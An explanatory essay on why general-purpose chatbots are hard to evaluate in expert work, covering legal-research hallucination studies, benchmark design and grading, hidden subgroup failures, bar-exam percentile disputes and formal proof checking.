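# Why general-purpose chatbots are hard to evaluate in expert work, and how domain experts find their flaws

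## What a general-purpose chatbot is and how it is tested

A general-purpose chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out written requests on almost any subject. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. People use them for recipes, holiday plans and school essays, and lawyers, physicians, translators and programmers use them for parts of their jobs. Measuring how well chatbots do this work is hard, and a discipline of testing has developed to address the problem.

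A chatbot runs on a language model, which is software that a developer has trained on huge amounts of text so that it can produce a fitting reply to whatever a person types. A general-purpose model is built to handle any request. The European Union's AI Act defines such models by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. In *General-purpose AI models*, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts them with specialised models, such as one that only checks components on a production line for faults.

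### Model, product and document search

Almost everyone uses a model as part of a product, which is the model plus whatever a company has put around it, such as a chat window, standing instructions, access to files, and sometimes a staff of editors who maintain the material it draws on. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Two products built on the same model can behave quite differently.

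Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sells law firms a tool called AI-Assisted Research. The tool looks specialized to lawyers, but when Magesh, Surani and colleagues examined it in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), it appeared to run on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that anyone could use through ChatGPT.

A professional product built on a chatbot mostly adds a document search, using a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A search engine picks out documents that look relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer from both the question and those documents. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. Without a search, a model asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* has to rely on what it learned in training, and for an obscure case it may give a plausible but wrong year. With a search, the program looks the case up. Many ordinary chatbots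 can now search the web too, so a document search no longer distinguishes a professional product.

Search can also fail. Most of these search engines rank documents by how closely their text resembles the question, but in law a closely matching passage can come from the wrong state or from before the rule changed. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a rival product, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, although no judge of that name ever served. The tool offered a real case that a different judge had decided and that almost nobody had cited since. Over about 200 questions, the three commercial tools in the study gave false or falsely sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time. That was less often than GPT-4 without a search, but far more often than advertising of "hallucination-free" citations suggested.

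Those tools date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but it still matters what exactly a test measures. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish tests of a model alone, of the whole system, and of a person working with the system. A good score at one of these levels is weak evidence about performance at the others.

### The parts of a test

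A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest benchmarks as pairing each input with a desired output, such as a film review with the word "positive". An engineer gives the model the reviews and counts how many of its outputs match the desired ones. Tests of professional work are more elaborate, but they still consist of a task, an answer, a scoring rule and a standard of comparison, and someone has to make a choice about each.

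Choosing the task includes choosing the particular questions, and that choice can make a score misleading. Paxton AI, a legal technology company, announced that it had scored above 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The questions asked whether one case had explicitly overruled another. Guha and colleagues point out that these questions were so easy that simple programs working from word counts get nearly all of them right. Thomson Reuters responded to the 33% error rate that the academic researchers had found by citing an internal figure of 10%. Both figures may be accurate for the questions used, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the company's questions.

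A model often gives different replies to the same prompt, so the tester must also decide how many times to ask and whether to count the best, worst or average reply. Prompting methods also affect scores. Google once reported that its Gemini model had beaten GPT-4 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, but it had prompted Gemini in a nonstandard way. GPT-4 scored higher when both models were tested under the same conditions.

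A scoring rule turns an answer into a number, which can be interpreted only against a standard of comparison. A score of 65% may be very good compared with last year's model but poor compared with a competent colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI graded models by what it expects of its own staff, the leading models scored 65%, but Epoch AI would still have rejected their work or sent it back for revision.

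### Scoring an open answer

Most professional writing has no single correct wording, so the scoring rule is the hardest part of a test to get right. Testers commonly handle this in three ways.

One approach is to keep an answer key and change the task to fit it. Two correct answers to whether an employer can fire someone for telling a coworker her salary may have almost no wording in common, so checking for identical text is useless. Older formulas that measure overlapping words often produce scores unrelated to what human readers think of the answers. Most legal benchmarks therefore turn the work into multiple choice or classification. An answer key catches wrong conclusions easily and consistently, but it cannot detect bad reasoning behind a right one, and reasoning is most of what a client pays for. A lawyer answering the same question would state the legal principle and apply it to the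 facts, while the model only has to produce the letter A.

Testers can instead ask people which answer they prefer. In a blind comparison, graders choose between two answers without knowing who or what wrote them, and each side's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Chatbot Arena, a widely cited public ranking, uses votes of this kind. Users enter their own question, read two models' replies and pick the better one. These votes reflect clarity, tone and usefulness, which no answer key lists, but voters cannot take into account errors they do not know enough to notice. The votes also only rank answers against each other, so a bad answer can win if the other is worse.

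In the remaining method, a domain expert (someone trained and practising in the field) writes a rubric for each task, which is a list of weighted criteria that graders use to check an answer. A rubric for a memo on a broken contract might give ten points for noticing that the deadline for suing has passed and three for naming the right statute. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for law and finance, has more than 1,100 expert-written tasks and over 19,000 criteria, or about seventeen per task. Because criteria can specify what a good answer must include, graders can use them to detect omissions, which voters without training in the field will usually overlook. But a rubric doesn't cover anything its author did not think to write down.

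Expert grading is expensive. Guha and colleagues noted in 2024 that ordinary online annotators cost $15 to $30 an hour, while a lawyer can cost more than $1,000. To save money, the field relies on AI judges, which are language models that grade another model's answers. A judge typically receives the question, a reference answer and the answer under test, and returns a score. Researchers don't yet know whether a general-purpose model can judge work that general-purpose models themselves get wrong.

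### The errors that matter in professional work

A single score also combines very different kinds of mistakes. Invented sources have had the most publicity, and the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 court decisions by May 2026. Practising lawyers worry about other kinds of mistakes as well.

| Kind of error | Example in law |
|---|---|
| Invented source: the authority does not exist | A brief in *Mata v. Avianca* relied on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a decision that no court ever gave (Charlotin) |
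| Unsupported citation: the source is real but does not say what the answer claims | An answer cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, for the right to same-sex marriage (Magesh and colleagues) |
| Outdated rule | Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current after the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022 (Magesh and colleagues) |
| Wrong jurisdiction | A question about employers' duties in Ohio gets an answer built on California decisions |
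| Missed issue | A memo argues at length that the other side broke the contract and never mentions that the deadline for suing has passed |
| Missing question to the client | A tenant asks how long she has to move out, and the answer gives a number of days without asking where she lives or when the notice arrived |
| Poor judgement | A letter threatens to sue the client's largest customer over one small unpaid invoice |

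The *Mata* brief and the abortion answer are real, and the other examples are illustrations. Tests most easily miss the errors in the lower rows. Magesh and colleagues used an unusually careful scheme that counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support. They also marked an accurate answer "correct" even if it addressed only part of the question. That was sensible for a study of hallucination, but it means the memo with the missed deadline could be marked correct if everything in it was true and properly cited.

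A computer can catch some of these errors without human help. A program can look up whether *Varghese* exists, and Charlotin has built an automated checker for references. Checking whether a real case supports the sentence that cites it requires reading the case. If the chatbot misses an issue, its answer contains nothing about that issue to look up.

### What a machine can check

In fields where a machine can check nearly everything, the abilities of current models are beyond dispute. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem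 Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

Every Lean proof has to pass a check by a small program called the kernel. The kernel might contain a bug, so the usual advice is to run other people's independent checkers too (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Within a day, dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's files, several checkers had accepted the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein also ran his own checks on university computers, and an independent kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A human-readable explanation took much longer than this verification.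 On 22 November, Rubinstein's guide to the proof was 265 pages long and still took thirteen intermediate claims as given.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but an expert must still read that statement and confirm that it is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example that looks just like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to another such cube, and that the same holds for higher powers. But whole numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement, which was part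 of Lean's standard library. They could read and discuss that definition, and the kernel checked the 17 million lines.

Software testing is a less strict version of the same arrangement. A programmer specifies what the code should return for certain inputs, and the computer runs the code and reports any mismatch. Tests can miss bugs in cases nobody thought of, but they are fast, inexpensive and the same for everyone.

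No program can verify a legal memo the way a proof checker's kernel verifies a proof. A lawyer has to read the cited cases, check whether they are still good law and bind the right court, compare their facts with the client's, and consider what the memo leaves out. Automated grading would also need an agreed definition of success, and Guha and colleagues observe that no universally accepted metric exists for what makes a contract "good". Equally competent lawyers may disagree for sound reasons about whether a claim is likely to succeed, unless it is plainly hopeless or plainly strong. In their 2024 chapter, Guha and colleagues suggest grading the arguments for each side in such cases instead of the prediction, which still requires a lawyer to read open-ended answers.

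Benchmarks tend to cover whatever is easy to grade, Hong and colleagues note, and the models they tested did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that call for judgement. This uneven ability is commonly called "jagged". The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the law blog post *AI Safety* (2026), applied the word to leading systems in February 2026. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, called the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee in tests that month, although two of them led Epoch AI's own index of AI capability.

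Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for a cover letter, a summary and a holiday plan will probably be impressed, with good reason. A property lawyer who asks it three questions from her own practice may get answers that overlook a deadline and apply a rule from the wrong state. It is not obvious how one system can produce both results, or why published scores so often match the first person's experience better than the lawyer's.

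## Why a high average hides failures in specialist questions

Simple arithmetic explains a good part of the difference. Take an invented chatbot whose users ask routine questions 95% of the time and specialist questions the other 5%. It gets 97% of the routine questions right and 40% of the specialist ones. Its average accuracy is

0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9415

or about 94%, which sounds like one mistake in every seventeen answers.

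If three people each ask this chatbot five questions, the chance that a given person gets at least one wrong answer is 1 − p⁵, where p is the chance that any one answer to that person is right, assuming the answers are independent.

| Who is asking | Chance that one answer is right | Chance of at least one error in five |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with only routine questions | 97% | 14% |
| Someone whose questions come from the whole mix | 94% | 26% |
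| A specialist asking about her own field | 40% | 99% |

The person with the cover letter and the holiday plan is in the top row, and the property lawyer is in the bottom row. Neither is exaggerating, and the published 94% is also accurate.

Independence here means that one wrong answer makes the next neither more nor less likely to be wrong. That is rarely true of a specialist's questions. If all five concern leases in the same state and the model relies on the wrong statute, it will probably get several wrong. In the extreme case, where the five answers are always all right or all wrong, the specialist's chance of meeting an error drops from 99% to 60%, and the chance for the user with mixed questions drops from 26% to 6%. Real figures should fall between these extremes, and in either case the specialist is much more likely to meet an error.

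Out of 1,000 questions from the mix, the chatbot gets 28 or 29 of the 950 routine ones wrong and 30 of the 50 specialist ones. Specialist questions are therefore a twentieth of the total but account for about half of the errors. Even so, a developer who wants a better average has little reason to work on specialist questions. Raising routine accuracy from 97% to 99% adds almost two points to the average, while letting specialist accuracy fall from 40% to 20% lowers it by only one. If one update did both, the published score would rise to 95%, but specialists would get half as many right answers as before.

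Random sampling gives a tester little warning that a model fails on specialist questions. A test of 200 questions from the mix contains about ten specialist ones. If the model gets four of those right, its true accuracy on specialist questions could easily be 20% or 65%. Estimating that accuracy to within ten percentage points takes about 92 specialist questions. To get that many, a tester would have to draw more than 1,800 questions from the mix, unless they know what to look for and collect specialist questions on purpose.

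### Hidden subgroup failure

A good overall average can hide poor performance on one important kind of case, a problem called hidden subgroup failure. Guha and colleagues take their example from medicine, where researchers call it "hidden stratification". A model that checked chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall, scored 0.87 overall but only 0.77 for patients without a chest drain.

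That score, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition higher than a randomly chosen one without it. It isn't the percentage of correct diagnoses. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The model put 13% of such pairs in the wrong order overall, and 23% in the group without drains.

A chest drain is a tube a doctor inserts to let out the air trapped around a collapsed lung. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed. A screening program is supposed to find patients whose collapsed lung is still untreated and can kill them. The drain shows up on an X-ray, so a model could do well on treated patients partly by recognising the drain.

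The average in the invented example was misleading because specialist questions were rare. The X-ray score is also flawed because it gives the same weight to a patient who is already being looked after and one who is in danger. Guha and colleagues argue that a decision to rely on a system can depend on its worst results as much as on its average. They suggest splitting the results of a legal research tool by type of question and area of law, and those of a lease-analysis tool by jurisdiction and type of lease.

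Knowing which split matters requires domain expertise. A radiologist knows that a drain means the patient has had treatment. An engineer looking at the same image may see a tube and not realize that it matters.

### Place and date in law

Legal questions fall into a great many subgroups because the right answer often depends on where the client is and when the events took place. In New York, for example, a landlord must demand unpaid rent and wait before seeking to evict the tenant. The Housing Stability and Tenant Protection Act of 2019 extended the wait after a written demand from three days to fourteen. The state's 2024 Good Cause Eviction Law limits the grounds on which many landlords can remove a tenant. It applied to New York City and let other municipalities opt in, so two tenants a few miles apart can have different rights under the same statute.

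When a rule has changed, a model's training text is likely to contain both versions, and it may contain more about the old one. Answers can also differ by state, so twenty common questions about tenancy have 1,000 separate answers across fifty states, not counting local ordinances or changes over time. A national test with a few hundred questions cannot include most of them.

Clients make this harder because they often don't mention the fact that decides which rule applies. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test built around this difficulty. The company Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote 1,860 scenarios in ten areas of Singapore law and gave them to 19 models. The test covers legal reasoning and whether a model recognises ambiguity, since applying a law to someone's circumstances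 includes knowing when to ask a question before reaching a conclusion.

There is some direct evidence that legal questions are harder when they involve several jurisdictions. For *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, put 200 questions about US law to four AI products, including ChatGPT, and to a control group of lawyers. Above the Law's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal And General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that scores averaged 11 points lower on questions that involved several states than on questions about one. Those products are more than a year old, so the size of the drop may have changed.

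More recent scores also differ between legal tests. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.51% on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a broad collection of legal reasoning tasks. The same month, it led the ranking in Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* with a lower score of 75.44%, on 262 expert-written questions about US immigration law. The two tests also differ in their tasks and grading, so the gap doesn't establish that the model is weaker in immigration law. Meeting an expert's rubric may be harder than completing a LegalBench task, whatever the area of law. A controlled comparison would keep the format and grader the same and change only the kind of knowledge tested.

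### Explaining the law and finding local help

Vals AI came closer to this in November 2026, in a test it ran with the investment firm NextLadder Ventures, which is also one of the investors Vals AI named when it announced a $40 million funding round. *Qwen 3.8 Max*, Vals AI's profile of the model that came first, calls the test the "Access to Justice Benchmark." The test measures how well a chatbot serves as the first point of contact for someone with a civil legal problem.

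Legal-aid experts helped develop 504 scenarios under the laws of California, Louisiana, Maryland, New York, Texas and Virginia. Vals AI used 252 of them for the published results and kept the rest for private checks. Another model, GPT-5, played the person seeking help. The chatbot could search the web and ask follow-up questions. An automated evaluator scored the exchange against rubrics written by experts.

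The 23 models met between 78% and 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts. They met between 30% and 50% of the criteria for identifying a specific service, such as a local legal-aid group or a court's self-help centre, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). Vals AI had set 80% of all criteria as the threshold for a dependable first contact. None of the models reached it, although Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came close with 76.37%. A reader who saw only that overall score would think Qwen was fairly good at every task, even though no model met more than half of the criteria for local referrals.

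Most of the models gave a general answer. For 21 of the 23, at least 70% of final responses included a national legal directory. That suggestion is correct in all six states, but the experts cautioned that users may still have to work out which listed program serves their area. A tenant with a court date next week needs an office that will take her call, so strict rubrics seem reasonable here, even though a directory is much better than nothing.

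The models could search the web, so gaps in their training text cannot fully explain their failures. They may have stopped searching once they had a safe general answer, or the local offices may have poor websites. The published scores do not show which explanation is correct.

The reliability of these figures depends partly on the automated grader, which may have applied the referral criteria more harshly than the others. But even the best referral score is 28 points below the worst explanation score, and random grading mistakes would not produce a gap that large and consistent across 23 models. The gaps among the top three models, by contrast, were within the test's margin of error. The test is much less informative about any one state, because its 252 scenarios cover six states, an average of 42 each, spread over many kinds of problem.

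As with the X-rays, the weak subgroup is important. A 2022 Legal Services Corporation study, cited by EconoTimes, found that low-income Americans got no help or inadequate help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A clear explanation of the law is useful to them, but many also need someone to represent them.

### Different answers to the same question

A model with 97% accuracy might answer 97% of questions correctly every time and the other 3% wrongly every time. Or it might answer any question correctly 97% of the time, with the errors falling at random. A tester who asks each question once gets the same score in both cases. A lawyer would care about the difference, because in the first case she can learn which questions to avoid, and in the second she has to check everything.

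In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested models on 544 prompts that need no specialist knowledge. For one prompt, the model must look at a picture and count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that have different names, wording or layout but the same logic. The researchers ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models, then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each, for a total of sixteen correct answers.

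This is a severe standard. Suppose a model gets three prompts in a family right in all six runs and misses the fourth prompt once. It has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%. But only five of the fifteen ways to pick four of the six runs on the fourth prompt avoid the mistake, so the family scores one third.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they solved every family at least once in sixteen tries. But their chance of getting all sixteen right averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time varied widely across all 18 models, from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

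The 86% also shows that the models' errors cluster. If each of the sixteen answers independently had a 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), well below 86%. The models must therefore handle most families reliably and fail repeatedly on a few. Even in a collection of tasks that people find easy, the average hides a small group of hard ones.

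The 86% figure does not measure how reliable chatbots are on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model from an earlier panel had failed it. The collection therefore leans towards known weak points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, whereas most legal questions involve no pictures. On the original prompts, individual volunteers working without tools answered correctly 90.8% of the time, below the single-try scores of the best models, but nobody measured how consistent the volunteers would have been over sixteen tries.

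The lesson for professional work is mostly about how to test a model. A lawyer who tries a question once and gets a good answer has learned that the model can answer it, but not whether a colleague who words it differently next week will get the same result.

### Testing a system that has no defined purpose

These problems would be easier to handle if a chatbot had a fixed job. A program that checks components on a production line comes with a specification of the parts and the faults it should catch. Testers can sample parts from the line, count the missed faults and draw conclusions about the rest. Some critics of general-purpose AI argue that no comparable test is possible for a system meant to do everything.

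According to one argument, a high test score is evidence about the tasks in the test and about little else. To generalise from a sample of tasks, one has to know which population it came from, and a system meant to handle any request has no defined population of tasks. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues similarly objected that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general AI. These benchmarks lack construct validity, they argued, because they do not measure the general ability they stand for. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible, instead of one system that is supposed to know everything.

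Purpose also determines what counts as a failure. "It depends on your state" is a reasonable reply to a student but a poor one to a tenant who has just received a notice. Guha and colleagues write that testers of a chatbot for tenants facing eviction should look at its tone as well as its correctness.

Raji and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT existed, and models have since become far more capable. This weakens their argument in practice, though not in logic, because success on thousands of varied tasks makes it more reasonable to expect success on the next one. But that expectation assumes that performance is fairly even across tasks, and the referral scores and the coffee mugs are reasons to doubt that assumption.

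General-purpose chatbots do have a population of tasks, which is the requests people send them. A developer could have experts grade a random sample of these conversations and publish the result. This would improve on exam questions because nobody would have to guess what users want, but it would produce the same kind of average this section began with. In the invented example, a random sample of real use gives 94%. The developer would have to sample specialist questions separately and in larger numbers, which again requires someone to say which subgroups matter. Past use is also an imperfect guide to need, because a property lawyer who gets three bad answers may stop asking, and her later questions would be missing from the sample.

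The other reply is to certify narrow claims about the chatbot rather than the chatbot as a whole. This can work well. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench*, for example, tests how accurately models calculate taxes and benefits for 100 US households by comparing their figures with the output of PolicyEngine's own software. On 30 September 2026, the best of 46 models, GPT-6 Sol, scored 95.0% for exact matches. Its abilities in other areas don't affect this result. Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* reports a similar test for SNAP, the US food-benefit program, using criteria that policy experts had validated. The best model scored 77%, a figure that an agency can use directly when considering a chatbot for its SNAP help page.

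However, narrow claims have to be very narrow. PolicyEngine notes that its test setup had switched off extended reasoning in three Claude models, so even a claim about one kind of calculation holds only for particular settings. Narrow claims can also take a lot of work to establish. If a tester asks n questions and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To support the claim that a chatbot gets notice periods in Ohio wrong less than 1% of the time, she needs around 300 correct answers with no errors. Doing the same for all fifty states takes 15,000 answers, or 2,500 hours of a lawyer's time at ten minutes each, and she has to repeat part of the work whenever the law or the model changes. Showing only that the error rate is below 10% would take 250 hours, which a bar association or a large firm could probably manage.

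The critics are right that nobody can test a general-purpose chatbot completely, and that a single general score is poor support for relying on it in a specialist field. Testers can still establish useful facts about particular uses if they name the use first, but they cannot keep users within the tested area. A production-line checker cannot give legal advice, but a chatbot with an excellent record on Ohio notice periods will also take a question about Louisiana inheritance, and the person asking may not know that only the first topic was tested.

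Human professionals don't have a fixed list of tasks either. A newly licensed lawyer may advise on nearly any area of law after an exam that covered only some of them, and the public mostly accepts this. Whether passing the same exam is equally good evidence of a model's broad competence depends on what the exam measures in people and in models.

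## Why passing professional exams does not show fitness for practice

In many American states, law graduates have to pass the Uniform Bar Exam, a twelve-hour test with 200 multiple-choice questions and eight pieces of writing. Clients then trust them with much that the exam didn't cover, mostly with good reason. Graduates who answered unfamiliar questions without any books must have learned a good deal of law. And someone who can write a sound essay about a contract can nearly always read a lease, see that a page is missing and ask the tenant when the notice arrived. Examiners can leave most of these practical skills untested because people who have the tested skills usually have them too.

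Whether a chatbot that passes a professional exam deserves the same trust as a person who passes it depends on the exam's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, where a benchmark has high construct validity if its scores are good evidence for the claims people base on them. A test can be valid for one group of test-takers and not for another. Bar examiners, for example, designed their exam for people and rely on facts about people that may not hold for a model.

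### What examiners take for granted

A human candidate can memorise only a fraction of the law, so she has to learn principles and reason from them. A model's training text includes an enormous amount of law, and may also include the exam questions and their answers (contamination). *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) argues that even without contamination, a closed-book exam is in effect open-book for a model.

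Examiners also adapt their questions to human limits. Contestants in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, may not use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these problems would not predict how well it works with larger numbers, which language models handle less accurately.

The bar exam is easier than practice partly because a typical question gives the candidate all the relevant facts in a page or less. A real tenant may not mention the date on her notice, and her lawyer has to realise that it matters and ask. Human candidates have practised noticing gaps in people's stories all their lives, but a model's correct exam answer is no evidence that it will notice one. Martínez notes that the Uniform Bar Exam also tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state, which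 is the law a client needs.

Researchers who build benchmarks often leave such assumptions unexamined. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 38% reused material from human exams or earlier benchmarks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators claimed, though the other benchmarks may still be valid. Only 16% used statistical tests or error estimates to compare models. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out most tests published by companies, including much of the testing in law.

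### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

The best-known claim that a chatbot passed a professional exam comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), which put GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam at 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile. News outlets and legal scholars widely repeated GPT-4's result.

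Martínez asked which test-takers OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for the one it reported. The closest match to OpenAI's figure was a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. GPT-4's score falls to the 68th percentile when compared with July candidates in Illinois.

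July candidates include repeaters too, so Martínez estimated a distribution for first-timers alone. Their average score is 287.6, and a standard deviation of about 35 fits the published estimates. GPT-4's 298 is then (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.3 standard deviations above the average, or at the 62nd percentile on a normal curve. To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, one has to remove everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. That is about 31% of first-timers, which leaves

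(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

The tables in the paper give this 45th percentile, although its abstract says 48th.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The written half of the bar exam is closer to a lawyer's daily work, and GPT-4 did much worse on it. Even that result is doubtful, because the lawyers who graded its essays had no official rubric and no training as bar graders, and at first they knew whose work they were grading. They compared the essays with "representative good answers" published by Maryland, but only the state's exam board knows how those answers scored. The multiple-choice result is more solid. When Martínez repeated the test, GPT-4 got 75.6%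 of answers right, compared with 75.7% originally. But its score depended on the prompt. It scored 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question, which is the 64th percentile of first-time test-takers, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples, which is the 87th.

The dispute was about GPT-4's rank. If the essay score is roughly right, GPT-4 passed comfortably and ranked at the 45th percentile of people who passed, close to the middle of the newly qualified. If a pass meant the same for a model as for a person, GPT-4 would have been an ordinary junior lawyer in 2023. Yet GPT-4 without a document search did even worse than the commercial tools on Magesh and colleagues' legal research questions, and the corrected percentile does not explain that result.

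Strong exam results have since become routine. In *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 High scored 88 out of 100 on 861 bar-exam and similar questions from four countries, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. In October 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* were within 0.3 points of each other. Models have scored lower on long written answers. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used 340 law exams from the University of Zurich. GPT-5, which is well behind the current models, had the best average on the open questions, at 70 out of 100.

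### Defining a concept and using it

A well-designed exam works for people because they misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to find out. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this into a definition. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation of a concept and *F* the set of all interpretations that people actually hold, right or wrong. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions *S* such that

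if *f* is in *F* and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept. But this guarantee covers only interpretations in *F*. If a model can misunderstand a concept in a way no person would, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

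An exam score predicts how well a model will answer other questions from the same exam much better than it predicts how well the model will handle a client's lease.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94% of the time. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time both at producing examples and at editing them. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When asked to recognise examples, the models answered about 28% of the questions wrongly. The paper reports this as a 55% failure rate because it uses a scale where random guessing counts as 100%.

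The experiment's weak point is its use of a correct definition as the keystone. Plenty of first-year law students can recite the definition of negligence and then misapply it, which is why law exams ask for more than definitions. The paper has no human comparison group for the harder tasks, only examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to make. In a further analysis, models also had to recognise several examples correctly before the researchers credited them with understanding, and their later answers were only modestly better under this stricter test. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are out of date, but the logical point about exams doesn't depend on them.

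Law professors found a similar gap in real exam answers. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), seven professors graded 189 essays by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. The average mark was 25.6 out of 100, just above the level at which a human candidate fails automatically. Among the essays with comments, the graders criticised weak application of the law to the facts in 13 of 36. When the prompt included sample answers and the relevant statutes, they made the same criticism of 10 of 36. If missing knowledge had been the main problem, we would expect supplying the law to help much more. All three models are now old, and better evidence comes from a study that gave newer models both exam questions and real cases.

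### From exam questions to real cases

Han and colleagues built LegalScope to compare the two kinds of work directly. Of its 861 exam questions, 603 come from the United States, 94 from China, 86 from the United Kingdom and 78 from Australia. An AI judge compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it from 0 to 4, and the researchers converted the marks to a 100-point scale.

The other half of the test uses 56 anonymised Chinese judgments, split into 138 legal issues. Each issue has two prompts, making 276 in total. One asks the model to defend the court's decision, and the other asks it to argue against it. Because the model has to argue both sides, knowing which side usually wins helps little. Each prompt summarises the facts, and the model may not search for information or add facts. It also has to work out which laws apply, because the prompt omits the ones the court cited.

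The AI judge scored these answers on whether the cited law is relevant to the issue, whether the answer keeps to the assigned side and the given facts, and whether the conclusion follows. Practising lawyers reviewed the case material. Two others, who had not helped build the test, regraded a small sample and often disagreed with the AI judge about individual answers.

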